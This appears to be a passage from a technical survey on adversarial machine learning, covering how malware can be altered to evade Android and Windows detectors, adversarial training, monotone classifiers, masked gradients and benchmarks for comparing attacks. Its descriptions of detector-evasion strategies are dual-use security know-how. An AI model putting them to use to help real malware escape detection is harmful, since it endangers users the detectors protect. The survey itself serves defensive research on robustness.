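The success rates against PAD-SMA and the other Android defences are measured on altered feature vectors, but an attacker needs an altered app that still runs and still does its harm. Some vectors that evade a detector don't correspond to any such app. A search over vectors can therefore find evasions that no attacker could carry out, and it can miss feasible ones if its limits are too strict.

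### Why a vector may have no program

A feature extractor is a function $\varphi$ that turns a program $z$ into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that this function generally has no inverse for software, because different programs can have the same vector and some vectors don't correspond to any program. Extraction isn't differentiable either, so the gradient shows how to change the vector but not how to change the program. Images mostly avoid the problem because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

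Features also depend on one another. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network traffic detector that records the number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. The first must equal the product of the other two, and a search that changes all three independently will almost always break this rule.

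Other dependencies arise because added code needs other code to work. Suppose a malicious app scores 1, and a score of zero or below counts as benign. Adding feature A lowers the score by 1.2, but any program with A also needs B and C, which raise the score by 0.3 and 0.4. Adding D lowers the score by 0.7, and any program with D also has E, which lowers the score by another 0.4.

| Features added | Score | Does a program have this vector? |
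|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | no |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | no |
| D, E | −0.1 | yes |

A search that can change only one feature picks A and reports success, although the detector would catch every real program with A. It rejects D, which would have worked.

### Conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues define a problem-space attack as a sequence of transformations $T$ that makes the detector mislabel the program $T(z)$. The attack has to meet four kinds of condition:

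- The attacker must have the transformations available. For instance, it may be possible to add material automatically but not to remove it.
- The program must keep its meaning, so malware must still do what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so this amounts to passing a chosen set of tests.
- The result must be plausible to a person who inspects it.
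- The change must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of redundant code before classification.

The last condition weakens some feature-space results. Grosse and colleagues kept apps working by only adding entries to their manifests, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a simple check for unused permissions could find and remove such entries.

Meeting the conditions usually changes more features than the attacker intended:

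$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation found by the feature-space search, and $\eta$ contains the side-effect features. In the example, $\delta$ adds A and $\eta$ adds B and C. The gradient doesn't determine the side effects, so they can help or hurt the attacker, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to projection, because the conditions move the proposed vector to one that a program can have. Projection onto the box has a simple formula, but the attacker usually can't compute $\eta$ in advance.

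They also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if there is a feature-space attack that respects the known limits on features, and that the converse holds if the attacker can also produce every permitted perturbation exactly. This is possible with pixels but rarely with software.

Pierazzi and colleagues ran their experiment on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malware. They attacked a linear detector that used Drebin features and a hardened version whose weights were spread more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could only add code. They altered the test malware that each detector had caught, 5,330 apps for the ordinary detector and 4,108 for the hardened one. Every altered app that their software produced evaded the detector it targeted.

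This 100% excludes apps on which the software failed with an error. The evidence that the altered apps still worked is also partly indirect. Pierazzi and colleagues designed the additions not to affect the apps' behaviour and checked that the apps installed and started, which does not test every function.

The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more features, but the overall statistics of the altered apps hardly differed between the two detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by perturbation size overstates the protection. The hardened detector also caught only 69% of the unaltered test malware, compared with 90% for the ordinary one.

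### Feature-space tests as a worst case

The first of the two theorems supports using feature-space tests as a worst case for the defender. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) likewise describes a feature-space attack as a theoretical upper bound. To keep the evaluation controlled, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested only feature vectors. They relied on an approximate inverse mapping from earlier work to connect these vectors to apps.

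Speed is another reason to search in feature space. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, projected gradient descent took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack on real files took 45 seconds. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) compromises by searching in feature space while enforcing the known dependencies between features.

However, the theorem concerns whether an attack exists, and a test only shows whether a particular search found one. The search may be too weak, as it probably was in the earlier tests of PAD-SMA. It may also have tighter limits than a real attacker. A cap of 20 changes isn't based on what keeps a program working, and real additions to a program can add many features at once. A defender can therefore trust a low success rate only if the search was strong and could make at least the changes a real attacker could. A high success rate shows a practical danger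 only if working programs can have the feature vectors that the search found.

### Training on vectors to stop programs

Adversarial training raises the same question, because defences such as PAD-SMA learn from altered vectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks. For Windows malware, they retrained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on 1,500 adversarial examples of each kind. They then attacked it with altered files, which they had run in an isolated environment to check that the files still worked.

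| Examples added to the training data | Accuracy under the realistic attack |
|---|---|
| None | 76.25% |
| Projected gradient descent | 76.83% |
| Evolutionary search, dependencies ignored | 75.35% |
| Evolutionary search, dependencies enforced | 75.75% |
| Realistic attack | 95.24% |

Enforcing the known dependencies made no useful difference in training, and neither did using four times as many feature-space examples. This weakens the case for the middle course, although examples that are useless for training could still be useful for testing.

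Detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, gave the opposite result. None of the examples from projected gradient descent satisfied the constraints of network traffic, yet training on them raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 0%, 71% and 85% on the three datasets to 100% on all of them. The realistic attack also changed features, but kept them consistent with real traffic. Text classification gave an intermediate result. On film reviews, training on misspelled words raised accuracy against synonym substitution from 5.5% to 9.3%, while training on synonym substitution raised it to 17.7%.

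Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to where the examples lie. In the botnet data, realistic and unrealistic perturbations pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, and both changed the same feature most. In the malware data, the similarity was 0.39, and the realistic perturbations were much larger, averaging 42 times the distance to the nearest benign program, compared with about 0.02 times for the unrealistic ones.

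The malware comparison therefore changes realism, direction and size at once, and larger feature-space perturbations might have helped more. The average of 42 is also doubtful. The paper prints a standard deviation of 629 next to one of the averages of 0.02, but 1,500 non-negative values with that average can't have a standard deviation that large. The 629 probably belongs to the 42, which would mean that a few extreme files dominate that average.

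Other work suggests that the right constraints can repair feature-space training. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) also found that such training may fail against real attacks, but that identifying conserved features and holding them fixed during the search removed much of the weakness. Conserved features are those that an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) recommends training on all the changes that are feasible in real programs and no others, and warns that unrealistic examples can make a model more vulnerable.

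### Attack and retraining as two levels

Even realistic examples may protect only against the attack that produced them, since the attacker can adapt to the retrained detector. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, describe this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*(\theta)),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

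In this formula, $x$ is the program itself, $D$ is the training data and $S(x)$ contains the changes that keep the program working. The attacker works at the inner level, finding the best change against a detector with parameters $\theta$. The defender chooses $\theta$ at the outer level, knowing that the attacker will respond. Adversarial training on images has the same structure, with a small ball of perturbations in place of $S(x)$.

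Nobody can solve this exactly for real programs, so Jurečková and colleagues alternate between the levels. They attack the current detector, add the files that evade it to the training data, retrain on all the data collected so far, and repeat until the attack produces almost no new ones. They tested a random forest on three malware families, and the table gives the share of malware that evaded it.

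| Family | No adversarial training | One retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

Retraining the detector once was nearly enough to stop the attack for Mokes. It barely helped for DCRat, where the attack found 155 new adversarial files in each of three rounds, then none. For Strab, the few remaining evasions took an average of 3,118 queries to the detector, up from 31. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on unaltered files.

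The experiment was small, with only 250 malicious files per family for training, validation and testing together. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 files. If none of 50 files evades detection, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%. Jurečková and colleagues also chose families on which the attack was known to work well, and used the same attack for training and testing. They describe the end point as an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains much by changing its strategy, but they showed only that this one attack had stopped succeeding, and a different attack might still work.

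### Classifiers whose score cannot fall

A defence can also build the attacker's limits into the classifier. A classifier $f$ is monotone if $x \le x'$ in every feature implies $f(x) \le f(x')$. An attacker who can only add features can't lower a monotone classifier's malicious score, whatever the side effects. The network without negative weights in the malware contest was monotone.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove a general version. If the classifier is monotone and none of the attacker's transformations can lower any feature, the detector still catches any malware it originally caught, however many transformations the attacker applies. The guarantee does not cover malware that the detector originally missed.

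Many features don't meet the first requirement. A feature that records a proportion falls when an attacker adds other material. If 20 of 100 items are of some kind, adding 100 others reduces their share from 20% to 10%. Gimenez and colleagues compared a standard set of several thousand Windows features with 40 that they chose because attackers would struggle to reduce them. They ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware files. Detection quality in the table is the probability that a malicious file scores higher than a benign one.

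| Features | Network | Detection quality | Files no attack evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Standard | monotone | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Hand-picked | ordinary | 89.9% | 100% |
| Hand-picked | monotone | 69.0% | 100% |

The monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary network when both used the standard features. Both withstood every attack with the hand-picked features, so the robustness in this test came entirely from the choice of features. The monotone network adds a guarantee against attacks outside the test, but loses about 21 points of detection quality.

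Gimenez and colleagues also tried learning suitable features from 1,033 adversarial examples. If an attacker can replace one function call with an equivalent one, the first call's count falls and the second's rises, but their sum doesn't change. A linear layer can learn such sums and pass them to a monotone network. This method reached 93.0% detection quality and 96.0% robustness on the standard features, but it covers only the kinds of change in the examples.

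The usual objection to monotone detectors is that they are less accurate, because no feature can count as evidence that a program is harmless. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that requiring monotonicity lowered an earlier detector's detection rate by 13%. It proposes a weaker property that applies only to malicious files. When an attacker inserts material into such a file, its label must not change to benign.

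Herzog and colleagues reduce the loss with a different architecture. Their network turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the app's features. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights. The network can also process features that first appear after training, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in their test period were absent from the training year.

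They tested it on Android apps spanning 30 months, retraining each month on 400 newly labelled apps. The table compares it with Grosse and colleagues' network under a white-box attack that only adds material to the apps. In the last two columns, the attacker alters all malware, and some of the altered apps enter the retraining data.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Evasion rate | F1, retrained under attack | Evasion rate, retrained under attack |
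|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 37.5% | 100% | 17.4% | 55.4% |
| Same, no negative weights | 13.1% | 0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Maximum-based | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% | 24.5% |
| Maximum-based, monotone | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 0% |

The evasion rates of zero follow from the mathematics and hold for any attack that only adds features. For the other rates, Herzog and colleagues used an earlier collection of additions with precomputed effects on the features, so these rates are estimates of what rebuilt apps would do.

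Monotonicity lowers the maximum-based detector's F1 by almost ten points when nobody attacks. Retraining brings the ordinary version within two points of the monotone one under attack, but this depends on altered apps reaching the analysts who label them. When the attacker also tried to avoid being selected for labelling, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 30.3%, while the monotone version's stayed at 38.4%. Neither result covers attackers who remove or disguise malicious features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that this is feasible but leave it out of their threat model.

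## How to tell a strong search from a weak one

If a search finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.5, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is at most 0.5, even if the search is crude. If the search finds nothing, the smallest perturbation may still be tiny. Mura and colleagues compare this to software testing, where finding no bugs doesn't show that there are none. Only an exhaustive search or a formal proof could guarantee robustness, and they consider both infeasible in practice.

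A search can therefore overestimate a classifier's robustness but can't underestimate it. If two searches give different accuracies for the same classifier, inputs and size limit, the lower accuracy is closer to the truth. Combining the searches can get closer still. Suppose one search fools the classifier on the first five of ten images and another fools it on the last five. Accuracy is 50% under each search, but 0% if the tester counts an image as correct only when both searches fail on it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend reporting this combined figure.

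### Accuracy curves and misleading averages

An accuracy curve shows the share of inputs a classifier still gets right as the permitted perturbation grows. Suppose two searches attack the same five images, all of which the classifier gets right without an attack. Search A finds adversarial examples for all five, at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8. Search B finds them for only the first two, at 0.3 and 0.5.

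| Permitted size | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% |

B did worse than A on every image, yet its average distortion over successful attacks is 0.4, half of A's 0.8. B's average is lower because it leaves out the three images on which B failed, which were also the hardest. The curve shows these failures because accuracy under B never falls below 60%, however large the permitted change.

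Counting each failure as an infinite distance and taking the median also avoids the mistake. The median is then 0.6 for A and infinity for B. But the median is a single point on the curve, and Cinà and colleagues object that it doesn't show whether an attack keeps succeeding at larger sizes.

### Hidden and misleading gradients

A search can fail badly because the defence gives it no useful gradient, as defensive distillation did. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose designers argued they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

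Some of the defences contained a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, both 0.66 and 0.67 become 1111110000, so a small change to the pixel has no effect and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues use the real encoding on the forward pass and replace it with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to adversarial examples.

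Other defences made random choices. One resized and padded every image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one choice was unreliable for the next. Attackers defeated it by averaging the gradient over a sample of choices at each step, although its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible".

A third group of defenses cleaned the image first with a long computation, and gradients vanished or exploded when backpropagated through it. PixelDefend, which moves each image towards more typical ones, had this problem. Attackers got around it by using a simpler approximation of the cleaning step on the backward pass.

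| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the size limit used for thermometer encoding. Adding the encoding to adversarial training therefore made the network less robust, probably because the encoding weakened the attack used in training.

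Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is failing for this reason:

- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradients works better than one with access.
- The search still fails on some inputs when the perturbation can be any size.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

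The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported one of these signs. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack left it at 80%. The Carlini–Wagner search also showed the third sign on the MNIST network CROWN-IBP, where the search nearly always failed even with no limit on distance.

Pintor and colleagues turned such signs into automatic checks. One check perturbs the input at random 100 times, by at most 0.001 in $L_2$ distance, and flags a problem if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. Another measures how much of the total fall in the loss came in the last ten steps. If it was at least 1%, the search probably stopped too early. A third detects attacks that fool a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself. They applied the checks to a Windows and an Android malware detector. They caution that a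 search can pass every check and still be weaker than some other attack.

Written advice alone has not solved the problem. Pintor and colleagues mention 13 defences that were published after detailed guidelines had appeared but still proved weaker than reported in later tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still treats masked gradients as an open problem. Its recent examples include TRADES, a form of adversarial training that masks gradients under some settings, and defences that clean images with a diffusion model, whose gradients testers had computed incorrectly.

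AutoAttack, the standard ensemble by Croce and Hein, gives partial protection against relying on a weak search. It runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, a version of the boundary-following attack FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail at the chosen distortion size. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under this test.

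### How much tuning matters

Even when the gradients are sound, a search with poor settings can miss adversarial examples. Mura and colleagues showed how much the settings matter in the HO-FMN experiments, where they tuned the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) to each of 12 defended networks under the $L_\infty$ norm.

Tuning each combination of loss, optimiser and step schedule took 32 trials and about four and a half minutes. Each trial attacked 128 images for 200 steps. The first eight trials used settings spread over the permitted ranges, and the rest used settings chosen with a statistical model that predicted the median distortion for untried settings.

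They then tested the tuned attacks on 1,000 other images per network. The table shows accuracy at the usual size limit for four of the networks. "Tuned FMN" is the combination that ranked first during tuning, and the Auto-PGD column shows the result for the better of its two losses.

| Network | Default FMN | Tuned FMN | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first network | 74.4% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
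| CIFAR-10, seventh network | 67.2% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ninth network | 63.5% | 59.6% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet, third network | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.4% |

Across all 12 networks, the default settings overstated accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the tuned ones. These errors are far smaller than those from hidden gradients, but they could easily change how defences rank on a leaderboard.

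Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beat Auto-PGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, but they counted whichever of three tuned combinations did best on the test images. The combination ranked first during tuning did better than Auto-PGD on four networks, tied on one and did worse on four. Most of these differences are below one point, or ten images, so the two attacks are about equally strong at that perturbation size. FMN is faster when the tester wants accuracy across all perturbation sizes. It took about 5 seconds for a batch of 128 images, compared with about 20 for Auto-PGD with a binary search over sizes, excluding tuning time.

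### Equal budgets in AttackBench

Papers that propose a new attack usually compare it with older ones under different settings and amounts of computation. AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 queries per input, counting each forward or backward pass as one query, so an attack that uses one of each per step can take 1,000 steps. It wraps the network in code that counts the passes, records the closest adversarial example seen so far, and returns zero gradients once the attack reaches the limit.

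It scores each attack with an optimality index. The reference is an imaginary best attack that, for every input, has the smallest distance found by any attack in the pool. Let $\rho_0$ be the accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ the size at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ the areas under the two accuracy curves up to $\varepsilon_0$. The index is

$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

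The score is 1 for an attack that matches the best known distance on every input and 0 for one that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$. In the five-image example, the area is the average distance, with failures counted as $\varepsilon_0$. If A and B are the only searches, $\varepsilon_0$ is 1.8 and the areas are 0.8 for A and 1.24 for B, so A scores 100% and B scores 56%.

Adding a third search that finds examples at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 lowers A's score to 72% and B's to 48%, although neither search has changed. The index measures the distance to the best attack in the pool, which may be far from the true minimum.

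Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best were σ-zero for $L_0$ (98.4%), the primal-dual attack PDPGD for $L_1$ (93.2%), DDN for $L_2$ (92.9%) and a targeted Auto-PGD for $L_\infty$ (97.6%). Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. No single attack reached 100% on average, which is a reason to use ensembles.

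Different implementations of the same method could score very differently. The table gives the index for five libraries' implementations of the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ search on CIFAR-10, with DDN from Foolbox for comparison.

| Network | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 84.8% | 65.3% | 98.0% |
| Trained for provable robustness | 58.2% | 58.3% | 44.0% | 46.6% | 60.3% | 88.7% |
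| Trained to resist unseen attacks | 81.3% | 77.0% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 44.8% | 97.9% |
| Gradient-hiding defence | 79.0% | 67.3% | 61.2% | 58.0% | 69.3% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 94.4% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 96.6% |

On the third network, the choice of library changes the score by 50 points. The TorchAttacks version stopped after an average of 460 queries there, and its perturbations were much larger than necessary. Its success rate did not reveal this problem because the attack succeeded on every image. The ART version uses two backward passes per step when one is enough, so it reaches its query limit sooner. ART's Auto-PGD did badly under the $L_1$ norm because its five restarts used up the queries before the attack could try smaller perturbation sizes.

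An equal allowance also particularly disadvantages the Carlini–Wagner search. AttackBench had to fit the search's whole series of weights into 2,000 passes, so the scores don't show what it can find in a full run. AttackBench also ran every attack with its default settings, and HO-FMN found that changing the settings can shift accuracy by a few points.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues used the optimality index to build ensembles from a pool of attacks. The pool contained σ-zero, FMN, DDN, ALMA, the two primal-dual attacks PDGD and PDPGD, and APGD<sub>min</sub>, with options for targeted runs and, for most of the methods, random restarts. It did not include the Carlini–Wagner search.

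They collected 30 robust image models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and used 17 of them to choose the ensembles. Starting from nothing, a greedy procedure repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the average index most per added query. It recorded the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. At the largest budget, the queries went to these attacks:

| Norm | Queries at the 12,000 budget |
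|---|---|
| $L_0$ | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| $L_1$ | APGD<sub>min</sub> 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| $L_2$ | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGD<sub>min</sub> 2,900 |
| $L_\infty$ | APGD<sub>min</sub> 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

DDN received no queries, although it was the best single $L_2$ attack in AttackBench. Adding a good attack to an ensemble helps little if it succeeds on the same images as the other members. Under the $L_2$ norm, about three quarters of the queries went to PDGD and ALMA, which combine distortion with a weighted adversarial loss but adjust the weight as they run. The absence of the Carlini–Wagner search from these ensembles is therefore not evidence against weighted sums, and nobody has tested whether a long run of that search would improve them.

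The 12,000-query ensemble was compared with AutoAttack on the remaining 13 models. The second column of the table gives the number of models on which the ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack's index over the whole curve. The last two columns compare accuracy at AutoAttack's usual size limit, where a positive gain means that accuracy was lower under the ensemble than under AutoAttack.

| Norm | Models matched or beaten, whole curve | Models matched or beaten, usual size | Mean gain at the usual size |
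|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| $L_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| $L_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The advantage is clearest for $L_2$, where 4,000 queries were enough for the ensemble to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 models over the whole curve. For $L_\infty$, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the perturbation size testers normally use it for.

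The whole-curve comparison is less direct because AutoAttack tests one perturbation size at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes per model and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the real curve is below those lines, the comparison understates AutoAttack's strength. This could matter for $L_\infty$, where the average indices differ by only about 0.3 points.

AutoAttack used between about 200 and 7,000 queries per image at its usual size, depending on the norm and how robust the model was. The ensemble uses its full query budget but returns an entire curve.

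### Rankings that depend on size and norm

The ranking of two defences can reverse as the perturbation size changes, because their accuracy curves can cross. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ size of 0.5, a network trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations was 71.1% accurate, while one trained against $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ perturbations together was 58.9% accurate. At larger sizes the second network was more accurate. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the $L_\infty$ ranking as the size varied.

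Scionis and colleagues avoid picking one perturbation size by ranking defences on the area under the whole curve. They divide this area by the area for an imaginary defence that matches the best real defence on each image. The two networks score almost the same, at 59.5% and 60.4%. The score still involves a choice, since it gives large, possibly obvious perturbations as much weight as small ones.

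The norm matters at least as much as the size. The table gives the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences by area.

| Trained against | $L_0$ rank | $L_1$ rank | $L_2$ rank | $L_\infty$ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| $L_2$ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| $L_1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| $L_0$ | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already lower than an established defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new defence, because further queries can only lower its curve more. This works as a rule for a leaderboard, but it doesn't prove that the established defence is more robust, because that defence's curve is also only an upper bound and a better attack might lower it below the new defence's curve.

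Such an attack might be of a kind missing from the pool. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool therefore can't fairly test defences that hide gradients.

These rankings also do not show which search is best for malware detectors. AttackBench and the 2026 ensembles cover only image classifiers, where even σ-zero, the strongest $L_0$ attack, does not have to produce binary changes. A fair comparison on binary vectors would have to measure distances after rounding and count every label check made during rounding as a query. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured distances on binary vectors when they evaluated Android defences, but they did not give the competing attacks equal numbers of queries.
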